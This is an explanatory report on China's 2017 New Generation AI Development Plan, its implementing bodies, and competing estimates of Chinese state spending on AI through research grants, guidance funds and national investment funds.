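# China's 2017 New Generation AI Development Plan and what the Chinese state funds in AI

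## The 2017 plan, its targets and the bodies that carry it out

The New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (新一代人工智能发展规划) is the Chinese government's long-term strategy for artificial intelligence. The State Council, China's cabinet, completed it on 8 July 2017 as document No. 35 of that year and released it on 20 July. It covers research, industry, public services, defence, education and law, with goals for 2020, 2025 and 2030. The goal for 2030 is for China to be "the world's primary AI innovation center" (DigiChina, *Full Translation*, 2017). The plan has no budget and leaves the amounts to ministries, local governments and companies, so it does not show how much the Chinese state spends on AI, or how much of that goes to making AI safe.

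### What a State Council plan does

A plan of this kind is closer to an instruction to officials than to a law or a budget. The 2017 plan's cover notice is a single sentence telling all provincial governments and ministries to implement the text carefully. The recipients then write their own programmes. In April 2018, for instance, the Ministry of Education issued an AI action plan for universities, *高等学校人工智能创新行动计划* (2018), whose stated purpose was to implement the 2017 plan (document No. 35).

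The plan's Chinese title also suggests guidance, because it uses the word *guihua* instead of *jihua*, the word earlier planners used, which suggests prescription. The government made that switch for its five-year plans in 2006, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *What to Expect From China's New Five-Year Plan*, though English translators use "plan" for both words.

*China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017), an analysis by the plan's English translators, appeared within days of the plan's release. In it, Rogier Creemers contrasted the plan with the Moon landing, which had one simple goal. He thought the AI plan looked more like a letter to Santa Claus, with many wishes and little on how to fulfil them, and that some phrases were there only to soothe parts of the bureaucracy. But he also warned against dismissing it, because officials spend real political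 capital on drafting a plan like this and would put considerable resources into it. That seems right, and it suggests that a promise to support some subject is evidence that somebody in government wanted it in the plan, but not yet evidence that anybody funded it.

### Why the government issued it

At a State Council Information Office (2017) briefing the day after the plan's release, vice-minister of science and technology Li Meng traced the plan to July 2016, when Xu Kuangdi and other members of China's national academies proposed a major state programme for AI research. The leadership quickly accepted the proposal and decided to write a national plan as well. The Ministry of Science and Technology, the National Development and Reform Commission (the state's economic planning agency) and the Chinese Academy of Engineering drafted the plan, with several hundred experts taking part.

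The State Council gave its reasons for the plan in the opening chapter. AI had become a focus of international competition, other major countries were publishing strategies, and China had to seize the initiative to protect its national security. The economy had entered what officials called a "new normal" and needed a new source of growth. China needed better public services because its population was ageing and its environment was under strain. AI would also help the authorities to "grasp group cognition and psychological changes in a timely manner" and so to keep society stable. The chapter includes a paragraph on risks, among them lost jobs, invasions of privacy and damage to social ethics.

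In 2017 the State Council said China was second in the world for AI papers and patents and among the leaders in speech and image recognition. It also said the country was well behind in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and short of top researchers.

The plan refers to an earlier three-year state programme for AI applications, which the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, has translated as the *"Internet+" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*. Triolo and Goodrich (2018) pointed out in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* that China's technology giants had put a great deal of time and money into AI well before the government set any targets.

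### The three steps and their yuan figures

| Year | Aim for Chinese AI | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Level with the world's leaders | Above 150 billion yuan | Above 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in theory; some technologies and applications lead the world | Above 400 billion yuan | Above 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | Leads the world overall; its primary AI innovation centre | Above 1 trillion yuan | Above 10 trillion yuan |

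Each step also includes a milestone for laws and ethical norms.

The yuan figures are targets for how much business the State Council hoped AI companies, and the sectors whose growth they drive, would be doing by each date. The trillion yuan for 2030 is not a pledge of public money, though it is easy to misread as one because the plan contains no sums other than these targets. The industry could reach a trillion yuan with little state support, or fall short despite a great deal of it.

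The core targets imply growth of a little over 20% a year from 2020 to 2030, which is ambitious but not absurd for a young industry. A bigger problem is that the State Council did not define "core" or "related", or specify whether "scale" means revenue or output. The total can change a lot depending on, for example, whether a carmaker counts once its cars have driver assistance. This matters most for the "related" targets, which are roughly seven to twelve times the core ones.

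### One new project and many old ones

The State Council called the design of the plan's research side "1+N". The "1" is a new central programme, the AI major project, for basic theory and for technologies that many industries could share. Its topics, typical of 2017, are big-data intelligence, perception across images and sound, swarm intelligence, systems that combine people and machines, and the control of unmanned vehicles. Natural language processing, the field that later produced chatbots, comes last in the plan's list of eight key technologies. Researchers in the major project also had to forecast AI's development and study its effects on the economy and society.

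The "N" stands for state research programmes that already existed or were planned. The State Council wanted two older megaprojects, one for chips and basic software and one for chip-making equipment, to support AI hardware and software. It told the managers of the National Key R&D Programs, central grants for applied research awarded through open calls, to give AI more support. The National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC), the country's main funder of basic research, was to back interdisciplinary work and free exploration. Separate major projects on brain science, quantum computing, robotics and big data would contribute results. The programmes for a deep-sea station and farm machinery had to demonstrate uses of AI.

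This makes sense as a way to organise research, but it makes the state's AI spending hard to total. Much of the state's AI research sits inside programmes with other names and purposes, so an analyst has to decide what share of a chip or brain-science programme counts as "AI", and the plan contains no rule for doing so.

### The resource chapter

The plan's fourth chapter, on resources, says that public money should guide investment while the market dominates. Government funds are meant to draw in larger sums from companies and investors. The chapter opens by calling for full use of existing funds and facilities, so a good part of the support was existing money redirected to AI.

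Under the plan, direct public funding goes to basic research, shared technologies, research bases, demonstration projects and turning laboratory results into products. Existing government investment funds, which buy stakes in companies, may back AI projects that meet their conditions. DigiChina's English version calls these "existing policy input funds", which obscures the fact that they are investment funds. The State Council also encouraged leading companies to set up their own AI funds, and hoped for money from venture capital, the stock market and partnerships between government and business. A later chapter adds tax relief for small AI companies and for research spending.

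The only sums in yuan in the full Chinese text of the State Council's *新一代人工智能发展规划* (2017) are the six industry targets. The plan gives no total budget, no annual figure for the major project, and no share for basic research or for safety. In an early analysis by Creemers and colleagues, Paul Triolo and Graham Webster wrote that the plan prescribes a high level of government investment, and Elsa Kania referred to significant funding. These descriptions fit the plan's call for more public money, but no number in it supports them.

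### The bodies in charge

The State Council gave overall coordination to the National Science and Technology Structural Reform and Innovation System Construction Leading Small Group. Most of the practical work fell to the Ministry of Science and Technology, which would run the AI major project with other departments and house a new office responsible for implementing the whole plan. The plan also calls for annual and mid-term evaluations.

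A separate advisory committee had the job of studying long-range questions and assessing major decisions on AI. The ministry announced the committee's members on 15 November 2017. Of the 27 members, most had academic or research backgrounds and five came from industry, according to CSET's *Profiles of Members of China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Strategic Advisory Committee*.

Triolo and Webster saw a bureaucratic motive in the arrangement. They thought the science ministry was losing influence and that a plan tying AI to nearly every other science programme helped keep it relevant. In March 2023, however, China's parliament passed a reorganisation that weakened the ministry and created a new Communist Party body to oversee technology policy, according to the summary of CSET's *Reform Plan for Party and State Institutions* (2023). Qian (2023) explained in *Governance Restructuring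 of China's Science and Technology System* that this body, the Central Science and Technology Commission, reports directly to the Politburo and has authority over the ministry. The same reform abolished the leading small group at the top of the 2017 plan, according to PolicyCN's *Details of New Central Sci-Tech Commission Revealed*.

The Ministry of Science and Technology kept responsibility for basic research and the national major projects. Its planning of high-tech industry moved to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, and its High Technology Research and Development Center moved to the NSFC, according to People's Daily's *重新组建科学技术部* (2023).

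### Safety, security and the word *anquan*

Chinese has one word, *anquan* (安全), for both "safety" and "security". English speakers tend to use "safety" for protection against accidents and unintended harm, and "security" for protection against attackers, spies and hostile states. Chinese readers have to infer the meaning from context, and in the 2017 plan the context often fits both.

The plan's section on supervising and evaluating AI *anquan*, which can mean "security" or "safety", uses the word broadly. It begins with national security and the protection of state secrets, then turns to AI's effect on employment in the near term and on social ethics in the long term. It also covers penalties for the misuse of data, the cybersecurity of AI products, and tests of AI systems for risk, uncertainty and interpretability (how far people can understand why a system does what it does). DigiChina's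 translators chose "security" for the heading, which suits the opening sentence but fits the part about jobs and ethics rather badly. "Safety" would have suited that part better but fitted the opening badly. The word is also ambiguous in budgets. A grant with *anquan* in its title might pay for defences against hackers, content control or research on whether a model behaves as its makers intended, and readers can't tell which from the title alone.

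### What has followed the plan

In December 2017 the industry ministry issued a three-year action plan for 2018 to 2020, available in English as DigiChina's *Translation* (2018). The State Council had set broad directions, such as becoming "world-leading", and the ministry added product targets that an outsider could check. By 2020, speech recognition in Chinese should reach an average accuracy of 96%, and translation between Chinese and English should exceed 85%. The best medical imaging systems should detect more than 95% of certain common diseases, with fewer than 1% false negatives. The ministry also set a performance target for chips.

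The 2017 plan itself is still on the books. The legal database entry in China Justice Observer's *The Development Plan for the New-Generation Artificial Intelligence (2017)* (2017) gives its status as "Valid". But newer documents now set the agenda. The State Council dated its "AI Plus" opinion 21 August 2025 and released it five days later. Its goals, in the English of the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), concern the use of AI far more than its invention:

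- By 2027, AI should be deeply integrated into six fields (science and technology, industry, consumption, public welfare, governance and global cooperation), and the adoption rate of new smart devices and AI agents should exceed 70%.
- By 2030, that rate should exceed 90%, and the "intelligent economy" should be a major source of growth.
- By 2035, China should have fully entered a new stage of intelligent economy and society.

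The full Chinese text of the State Council's *国务院关于深入实施“人工智能+”行动的意见* (2025) does not mention the 2017 plan. It gives the coordinating role to the National Development and Reform Commission rather than the science ministry. It calls for more fiscal and financial support, "patient capital" and government procurement but, like the 2017 plan, gives no sums.

AI then moved to the centre of general economic planning. In March 2026, China's legislature passed the 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, which promises "extraordinary measures" for AI and other frontier technologies, according to MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026). In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), the economist Martin Chorzempa counted 52 mentions of AI in the plan, compared with six in the 2021 plan, and Triolo called AI the organising logic of a broad industrial transformation. The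 new plan aims to widen the use of AI and build up computing power, algorithms and data. It includes very large computing clusters, government purchases of computing services and a cautious line about exploring artificial general intelligence. Its AI research priorities range from high-performance chips to interpretability and data security. Triolo also observed that five-year plans have long since become high-level guidance, so the new plan's priorities lead to funding as indirectly as those of the 2017 plan did.

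Planners also still set targets in yuan. China Daily's *15th Five-Year Plan* put the expected size of AI-related industries above 10 trillion yuan, the same figure that the State Council chose in 2017 for 2030. Local governments are again writing their own AI plans. The Chongqing Municipal People's Government issued its *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* on 31 July 2026. It repeats the 90% adoption goal from "AI Plus" and adds a 2017-style target of more than 250 billion yuan by 2030 for the core industries of the city's "intelligent economy".

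## What the central government spends on AI research

The 2017 plan has no budget, so estimates of what Beijing spends on AI research have to be built up from individual grant programmes. The three most important are NSFC, the National Key R&D Programs, and the AI major project at the centre of the plan's "1+N" design. All three award money through open competitions, so outsiders can study their calls and grant lists. Other state research funding is harder to trace. Acharya and Arnold (2019), in the CSET study *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending*, thought the State Key Laboratories probably spent about 8.2 billion yuan in 2018, but could not tell which fields received it.

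### The three grant channels

NSFC mostly pays for basic research that scientists propose themselves. It selects projects by merit review, and about 12% of applications to its largest category, the General Program, succeeded in 2025, according to Yicai Global's *China's Basic Research Funder to Back Nearly 70,000 Projects* (2026). It also runs themed programmes, including one on "explainable and generalizable" AI. That programme's current call, NSFC's *可解释、可通用的下一代人工智能方法重大研究计划2026年度项目指南* (2026), invites proposals on the theory of how deep learning works, methods that need less labelled data, and uses of AI in science. NSFC is the easiest of the three channels to study because analysts can search for AI terms in commercial databases that list the titles, abstracts and amounts of its grants.

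The National Key R&D Programs address practical problems that officials choose in advance. A ministry publishes a list of tasks, and teams from universities, institutes and companies compete for them. In December 2025 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology opened seven programs, including industrial software, intelligent robots and new-energy vehicles (*工业和信息化部关于发布国家重点研发计划“工业软件”等7个重点专项2025年度项目申报指南的通知*, 2025). Each bid must cover all the research and targets listed under its topic.

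These calls can include a budget for a whole programme, but usually not for each task. For example, the Ministry of Science and Technology's *“云计算和大数据”重点专项2018年度项目申报指南* (2017) offered 625 million yuan for 20 to 40 projects on cloud computing and big data. Some of the work was on "human-like intelligence" and some on data-centre infrastructure, but the call doesn't give a separate budget for each.

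The AI major project also funds research through calls with fixed tasks. Its AI spending is easier to count because the whole programme is nominally about AI.

### The major project's call of June 2026

The project is now titled a National Science and Technology Major Program and has its own office. Shanghai's city government seems to help administer it. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Science and Technology took the applications for the first call of 2025, according to its *Application guidelines released for first-batch 2025 projects under China's AI initiative* (2025).

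The office published its first call of 2026 in mid-June and accepted applications from 23 June to 17 July. Under the official notice, research institutes, universities and companies could apply, but state organs could not. Each application needed the backing of a ministry, a provincial science department or another approved body. The office checks the paperwork, applicants defend their proposals before experts, and the office picks the winners on the experts' advice. It reviews the funded projects at set points and can change its support for them.

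*2026 National Science and Technology Major Program on "Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence"* (2026), an English summary by NYU Shanghai, also lists limits on people and partners. A project can normally have up to five sub-projects and ten institutions. Its leader must have a doctorate or a senior title, must have been born in 1966 or later, and must spend at least six months a year on the work. People who already lead a project in this or another major programme, or in the National Key R&D Programs, can't apply to lead one here, which presumably keeps a few well-known professors from leading many of the projects.

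The tasks themselves are in an annex, the Office of the National Science and Technology Major Program on Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence's *新一代人工智能国家科技重大专项2026年度第一批公开项目申报指南* (2026). There are six, each lasting two years, and all of them concern AI for scientific research:

- AI agents for nine fields, such as chemistry, high-energy physics and drug discovery (up to 18 projects)
- data tools for ten disciplines (10 projects)
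- data pipelines at large research facilities (up to 10 projects)
- a storage system for scientific computing (1 project)
- a programming framework for Chinese hardware (1 project)
- tools to detect and repair scientific errors in AI output (3 projects)

That makes up to 43 projects. The targets are very specific, and some are rather optimistic. Within the two years, teams building the scientific agents have to reach a 95% success rate on their field's main tasks, sign up 30,000 researchers and produce at least five scientific breakthroughs.

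The annex gives no total budget or amount per project, but it requires each project to raise at least four yuan elsewhere for every yuan from the state. This matching money can't come from other central or local government project funds, so the state pays at most a fifth of the cost. If a university announces a 50-million-yuan project under this call, at most 10 million yuan of that would be state money.

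### What the earlier calls cost

The Ministry of Science and Technology did publish totals for earlier calls. The first guide, *科技创新2030—"新一代人工智能"重大项目2018年度项目申报指南* (2018), listed 870 million yuan for 16 tasks. The guides for 2020, 2021 and 2022 have the same title with the year changed.

| Call | Planned state money | Tasks | Minimum matching money per state yuan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 870 million yuan | 16 | 1 for shared technologies, 2 for sensors and chips |
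| 2020 | 560 million yuan | 22 | 1 for sensors and chips, 2 for shared technologies and applications |
| 2021 | 534 million yuan | 21 | 2 for most tasks, 4 for two farming tasks |
| 2022 | 472 million yuan | 16 | 2 for most tasks, none for basic theory and most AI for science |
| 2026, first batch | No total in the guide | 6 | 4 for all tasks |

These sums are smaller than the plan's language might suggest, and they fell by almost half between 2018 and 2022. Most projects from these calls run for three to five years, so the 2018 total of 870 million yuan comes to between 174 and 290 million a year.

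The calls may also omit part of the programme. The 2026 annex covers "open" projects, and several of the winners must integrate their results into larger platforms run by a "responsible unit". The annex does not include any money the state pays that unit for the platforms. Public access to the documents is also inconsistent. The ministry marked its 2022 guide as visible only to registered users of the state's research system, and copies of such guides tend to reach the public through university websites.

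### An estimate for 2018

Estimating a national total from a few programmes requires guessing what share of all government research is about AI. Acharya and Arnold showed each step of their guess. They started from the finance ministry's accounts for 2018, which divide research spending into basic research, applied research and experimental development. They then used NSFC as a sample of basic research and the National Key R&D Programs as a sample of the other two categories, and assumed that the AI share in each sample held for all the spending it represented.

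| Type of research | Government spending, 2018 | Assumed AI share | AI spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 64.9 billion yuan | 1–3% | 0.65–2 billion yuan |
| Applied research and development | 371.8 billion yuan | 3–10% | 11–37 billion yuan |
| Defence (a rough guess) | Up to 185 billion yuan | 1–10% | 1.8–19 billion yuan |
| Total | | | 13.5–57.5 billion yuan |

The estimated total is $2.0 billion to $8.4 billion. This covers the whole Chinese state, because the finance ministry's figures include local as well as central spending, so the central government's own share would be lower.

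The 1–3% for basic research is the more reliable of the two civilian estimates, because two methods gave similar results. A keyword search of NSFC grants starting in 2018 found 1,268 related to AI, worth $118 million, or 3.1% of grant funding. In NSFC's own statistics for its General Program, the share was 1.2% for "AI" alone and 3.2% with "automation" included.

The share for applied work is much less certain. Acharya and Arnold reviewed 40 calls from the National Key R&D Programs, issued between October 2018 and August 2019, which described 594 sub-projects. They counted 22 sub-projects as AI under a strict definition, which required an explicit mention of AI, intelligent systems or a method such as neural networks. A broader definition that also included robotics, autonomy and anything "smart" raised the count to 85. The calls gave no budgets for individual sub-projects, so Acharya and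 Arnold assumed that each programme split its money equally among its sub-projects. On that assumption, AI received 3% of the funds under the strict definition and 13% under the broader one. They cut the upper figure to 10% because much of the "smart" money probably went on hardware.

Most of the estimate comes from this step, since applied research and development makes up about 80% of the low total and 65% of the high one. The 40 calls covered 13.6 billion yuan of planned spending, and the researchers applied the result to 371.8 billion, so each yuan they classified as AI counted about 27 times.

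The defence figure is even weaker. About 309 billion yuan of the government's science spending in 2018 had no stated purpose. Acharya and Arnold treated the full amount as the most that could be military. They assumed that 60% of it was research and that the armed forces spent roughly the same share on AI as civilian agencies did, but they had no direct evidence for the second assumption.

They asked readers to take only rough orders of magnitude from the numbers and not to cite the individual components on their own. They concluded that China's government probably spent a few billion dollars on AI research in 2018, and at most something closer to ten billion. They had low to moderate confidence in that estimate, and more confidence that the figure was not in the tens of billions.

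The AI major project's four calls with published totals add up to about 2.4 billion yuan over several years, less than a fifth of the lowest estimate for 2018 alone. If the estimate is even roughly right, most of the state's AI research money did not go through the programme that the 2017 plan created for it.

### The $70 billion claim

The CSET study was partly a response to a much higher estimate. In July 2018 VeraLinn Jamieson, a US Air Force general, said in a speech that China's total spending on AI systems was $12 billion in 2017 and would reach at least $70 billion by 2020. Acharya and Arnold pointed out that Jamieson did not specify that the money was for research, or even that it was public, and that the method behind the estimate is not public. Commentators nevertheless compared the $70 billion directly with the roughly $4 billion that the Pentagon planned to spend on AI research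 in 2020.

Jamieson's figure of $70 billion is hard to believe as an estimate of government spending on AI research. The finance ministry's 2018 accounts show $63.3 billion for research and development in all fields. Adding Acharya and Arnold's highest estimate for defence research brings the total to about $90 billion, and AI would have had to account for more than three quarters of that. Jamieson's figure could still be right for some broader measure, such as all purchases of AI systems by companies and governments, but nobody can check it without knowing what it includes.

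### A count of $138 million

Two months after the CSET study, the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that advises the US government, published a far smaller figure. *A Brief Examination of Chinese Government Expenditures on Artificial Intelligence R&D* (Colvin, Liu and colleagues, 2020) found $138 million of Chinese civilian spending in 2018 that was at least partly comparable with American federal spending on AI research. It consisted of $32 million from NSFC, $24 million from the National Key R&D Programs and $82 million from the major projects.

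They called this a lower bound and did not try to estimate a national total. The CSET range is about 15 to 60 times higher, mainly for two reasons.

One reason the estimates differ is the definition of AI. Colvin and colleagues used the categories of the US government's research budget, which count a project as AI only if it does not mainly belong under another heading, such as robotics, cybersecurity or large-scale data analysis. By this test, only 0.7% of the money in the National Key R&D Programs was for AI, compared with CSET's estimate of 3–13%. They also examined $131 million of major-project money, probably the AI major project's first call converted into dollars, and counted only $82 million of it as AI. The test is strict for American spending too, since about a third of the AI-focused money they identified in the 2020 US budget fell outside the AI category.

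The other, more important reason is extrapolation. Colvin and colleagues estimated what CSET's approach would give for the same three channels, without scaling anything up, and got $211 million to $452 million. That is roughly one and a half to three times their own figure, a modest difference for this subject. Acharya and Arnold reach billions only by applying their percentages to all government research and adding defence.

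The two reasons can be combined by putting the narrower shares, 1% for basic research and 0.7% for applied work, into CSET's formula. This gives about 3.3 billion yuan of civilian spending, a little under half a billion dollars, compared with CSET's own civilian range of $1.7 billion to $5.7 billion.

Colvin and colleagues would object to that calculation because they held that no credible national total is possible. NSFC and the National Key R&D Programs made up only about 10% of the roughly $60 billion that central and local governments spent on civilian research in 2018, and Colvin and colleagues thought it unlikely that anyone could examine the other 90% in similar detail. Both teams had also chosen programmes already known to fund AI, so AI's share of spending elsewhere may be lower than in their samples. These are strong reasons not to treat $2.0 billion or $8.4 billion as a measurement,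 but they weaken CSET's main conclusion less, because if the samples overstate AI's share, a total in the tens of billions is even less likely.

### More recent figures

All of these estimates cover a year before large language models became a priority for governments, and the general budget figures since then are little help in estimating AI spending. Chinese government spending on research and development grew by about 90% between 2013 and 2023, to $133 billion, while American government spending grew by about 12%, to $155 billion, according to Caixin's *China Poised to Overtake U.S. as Top Public Science Funder* (2026). These figures are adjusted for purchasing power to account for lower prices in China, so the $133 billion can't be used directly in CSET's formula, which uses market exchange rates.

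The overall budget grew by between 6% and 7% a year, so if AI's share had stayed at its 2018 level, spending on AI research would have risen by roughly 40% by 2023. CSET's high estimate is more than four times its low one, so uncertainty about AI's share matters far more than growth in the overall budget. That share has probably risen since 2018.

NSFC's latest results also don't show how much of its funding goes to AI. NSFC will fund more than 69,560 projects in 2026, about 31% more than in 2025, Yicai Global reported in August. Most of the increase comes from one category of three-year grants for early-career researchers, which grew by 12,046 projects, or 50%. The report gives no total in yuan and no breakdown by field, so it is unclear how much the number of AI projects changed, if at all.

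It is easier to find out what recent calls fund than how much they spend. The University of Marburg's *China's AI Priorities Reflected in Latest Science Funding Call* (March 2026) summarises an analysis by Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, a German research institute on China. Arcesati examined an NSFC call on AI for science, with projects in fields such as fusion energy and biomanufacturing, and found the individual grants relatively modest but part of a systematic effort. The major project's June call also focused on AI for science, whereas its 2018 tasks ranged from new neural networks and game theory to robot manipulation and chips.

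## Local governments, state investment funds and the AI industry

Chinese governments also invest in AI companies, and research grant totals don't include this money. Much of it goes through guidance funds (政府引导基金), which are state-backed and buy stakes in businesses the government wants to grow. Local governments set up most of these funds. Claims about Chinese AI spending often include the funds' announced sizes, which are very large, but far less money reaches AI companies.

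### How a guidance fund works

Luong, Arnold and Murphy (2021), in *Understanding Chinese Government Guidance Funds*, pieced together the usual procedure from hundreds of Chinese-language documents. For a city that wants a fund of 10 billion yuan, it would go roughly like this:

1. The city announces 10 billion yuan as its target and commits 2 to 3 billion from its own budget.
2. It looks for the other 7 to 8 billion among outside investors. Officials call this money "social capital", but a lot of it comes from state-owned companies and state banks.
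3. A fund manager chooses the investments and runs the fund from day to day. The manager may be a professional firm, a state investment company or a body that the city created for the purpose.
4. The fund buys stakes in companies, or puts money into smaller "sub-funds" that do so. The stakes are usually too small to give it control, according to Caixin Global's *Four Things to Know About China’s $670 Billion Government Guidance Funds* (2020).
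5. Years later the fund sells its stakes, for instance after a company lists on a stock exchange, and the investors share the proceeds. The whole cycle often takes about ten years.

The companies don't have to repay the money as they would a loan, so the investors lose it if the companies fail. To attract other investors, the government may give up part of its return or cover their losses.

"Social capital" can include very little private money, as the first phase of China's national chip fund, the "Big Fund", shows. The fund isn't strictly a guidance fund, but commentators often treat it as the model for one. In the first phase, the finance ministry held 26%, the investment arm of the China Development Bank 23% and the state tobacco company 14%. A commentator quoted by Luong and colleagues says no private investor took part.

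### From targets to money invested

A fund's announced size is a fundraising target. Outside investors may not contribute, the manager may not find suitable companies, and the fund invests the money it does raise over several years. In early 2020 China had 1,741 guidance funds with combined targets of 11 trillion yuan, but they had raised only 4.76 trillion. When national auditors checked a sample of provincial venture capital funds in 2018, one in six had never made an outside investment.

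Acharya and Arnold took these losses into account when they estimated the most that guidance funds could have invested in AI in 2018:

| Step | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Announced targets | 48 funds that seemed to focus on AI or other advanced technology | $628 billion |
| Money raised | At most a third of the target, as for guidance funds in general | $209 billion |
| Money invested in 2018 | A fifth of the money raised, the Big Fund's pace | About $40 billion |
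| Money invested in AI | 5–20%, about twice the AI share they assumed for research programmes | $2–8 billion |

They thought the true figure was probably lower, and most of their assumptions were generous. Several of the 48 funds were only months old, and the Big Fund invested unusually fast. If the funds spread their money evenly over ten years, they would invest a tenth each year, which would halve the estimate to between $1 billion and $4 billion.

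The $2–8 billion also includes outside investors' money. If governments supplied the usual 20–30%, their direct contribution would be between $0.4 billion and $2.4 billion, although state companies and banks would have added more. The companies that received the investment would have spent only part of it on research, so it makes no sense to add this estimate to CSET's figure for research spending.

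However, the estimate could be too low. It covers only 48 of the more than a thousand funds China had, and funds without a stated focus on technology may also have bought stakes in AI companies.

### A count of $184 billion

The later study *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) traced recorded investments instead of scaling down targets, and found that almost every government fund held some AI investments.

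The four economists matched two commercial databases of venture capital deals with Tianyancha, a database of company registrations and shareholders. They needed Tianyancha because government funds put 73% of their money into other funds, which often invest in further funds. The economists traced shareholdings through up to four layers until they reached a company that made or sold something, and could link more than 90% of the money to such companies.

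They found 1,863 government funds with $912 billion in capital. Between 2000 and 2023 these funds put $184 billion into 9,623 AI companies.

The meaning of the larger number, $912 billion, is unclear. In the introduction it is the amount the funds invested in the decade to mid-2023, but in the data section it is their total capital, some of which could still be unspent. SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a summary from Stanford, wrongly implies that the AI money went to 1.4 million firms. The economists found that many AI firms in the company register, but fewer than 1% of them received anything.

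The $184 billion is a total for more than two decades, while CSET's $2–8 billion is for 2018 alone. Spread evenly, the $184 billion comes to a little under $8 billion a year, about the top of CSET's range. But AI investment grew steadily from 2015, so the recent years must be well above that average. If all of the money had been invested between 2015 and mid-2023, the average would be about $22 billion a year. Investment in 2018 could therefore have been higher than CSET's upper bound.

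The definition of AI probably explains much of the remaining gap. Beraja and colleagues counted a company as an AI firm if its registered line of business included keywords such as "big data", "robotics" or "automation". A maker of factory equipment could qualify, and all investment in it would then count as AI investment. China's industry minister, Li Lecheng, put the number of AI companies at just over 6,200 in 2025, according to Xinhua's *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025* (2026). That is fewer than the 9,623 AI firms that Beraja and colleagues found had received government money.

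The study is better evidence of large-scale investment by state funds than CSET's estimate, because it is based on actual deals. But the $184 billion went to a broad group of technology companies, so the amount invested in AI, narrowly defined, must be smaller.

### The two national funds of 2025

In January 2025 the central government's chip investors helped set up the National AI Industry Investment Fund. Its registered capital is 60.06 billion yuan (about $8.2 billion), according to The Standard's *60b yuan AI giant up and running*. Some accounts give 600 billion yuan, which is ten times too high, probably because of a mistake in translating the Chinese unit *yi*, which is 100 million. Chinese reports such as Huanqiu's give the sum as 600.6 *yi*.

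The AI fund's money comes from the third phase of the Big Fund and from an investment firm under a Shanghai state-asset manager. The third phase has 344 billion yuan of registered capital from the finance ministry, state banks and other shareholders, according to TrendForce, a market research firm. Adding the two funds' totals therefore counts some of the money twice.

The national venture capital guidance fund has a much larger expected size but focuses much less on AI. When the head of the National Development and Reform Commission announced it in March 2025, Nover's *China announces a state-backed AI fund* reported an expected size of $138 billion, or about 1 trillion yuan. The fund opened on 26 December, and its first preliminary deals also covered chips, quantum technology, biomedicine, aerospace and energy, according to Xinhua's *China unveils national venture capital guidance fund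 to boost innovation* (2025).

Ouyang (2025) reported in *State VC fund primed to back future sectors* that the central government is putting 100 billion yuan into the fund, a tenth of the headline figure. That averages 5 billion yuan a year for all sectors over the fund's 20-year life. The rest of the money has to come from local governments, state companies, banks and private investors, who can invest through three regional funds or the more than 600 sub-funds planned below them. The sub-funds may average at most 1 billion yuan each, so 600 of them would hold no more than 600 billion.

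At the launch, the regional funds signed statements of intent with 49 sub-funds and 27 projects. Two months later, officials still called the trillion yuan an "estimated total scale", according to Xinhua's *China ramps up financial support for tech innovation* (2026).

### What Shanghai and Tianjin promised

Local governments responded to the 2017 plan by promising very large sums. Tianjin announced an AI fund of 100 billion yuan in May 2018, and Shanghai announced one of the same size that September. Together the two funds came to about $29 billion, more than three times CSET's highest estimate of what the whole Chinese state spent on AI research that year.

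Acharya and Arnold noted that Shanghai's fund began work in August 2019 with a tenth of its target, which is about 10 billion yuan. That was its starting capital, not the amount it had invested in companies. It is unclear how much Tianjin's fund raised.

Shanghai has since made a smaller but firmer commitment. Its Future-oriented Industrial Fund has a 15-year life and 10 billion yuan, all from the government, according to China Daily's *Shanghai fund to start selecting sub-funds soon* (2025), so it doesn't need to find outside investors. But the fund isn't only for AI, and it averages less than 700 million yuan a year.

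Other cities still announce larger targets. The Shenzhen city government's *深圳市促进风投创投高质量发展行动方案（2025－2026）* (2025) sets a goal of a trillion-yuan group of industry funds by the end of 2026, which would serve the city's whole list of emerging and future industries.

Cities also give AI companies direct subsidies, including vouchers that cut the cost of computing time. These could matter more to a small company than a fund that may never invest in it, but it is hard to find out how much any city has paid. Slightly more is known about central schemes. *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (Luong, 2024) described a programme worth more than 10 billion yuan between 2021 and 2025 for "Little Giants", small specialised companies in strategic industries, of which AI was only one.

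### Corporate money

Large companies now invest far more in AI than these funds do. Researchers led by Zhang Yu of Renmin University expected Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and China's three big telecoms operators to invest 490 billion yuan in AI in 2025, according to China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance* (2025). That was 179.9 billion yuan more than in 2024, an increase three times the registered capital of the National AI Industry Investment Fund, which will presumably take years to invest its money.

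The state controls the three telecoms operators, so not all of this is private. Other companies often have a mix of state and private owners too. Luong told the commission that a subsidiary of a state-owned electronics group holds 36% of Hikvision, a surveillance company that uses AI. The state is also a customer, and Beraja and colleagues put government purchases of AI at $5.6 billion a year.

Government funds don't seem to favour AI much more than private investors do. AI firms received 23% of the money that government funds invested and 21% of private venture capital investment. The difference is surprisingly small, given that the central government had made AI a national priority. One possible explanation is that both kinds of investor were following the same trend.

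### Waste, and the case for the funds

Most of the criticism of guidance funds comes from inside China. By mid-2019 cities and districts had almost 1,300 of them, and one city in central China had nearly ten for "strategic emerging industries" alone. A market research firm that Luong and colleagues quote complained that many regions had started AI funds despite having few AI companies. The funds' managers then had to stretch the rules to find anything to invest in.

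The funds also tend to avoid risk. They are supposed to support young companies that private investors find too risky, but in 2018 only about 6% of their investments were at the earliest, "seed" stage. Almost three quarters were in companies that were expanding or mature. Officials have good reason to be cautious, since they can get into trouble for losing public money and gain little if a risky company succeeds.

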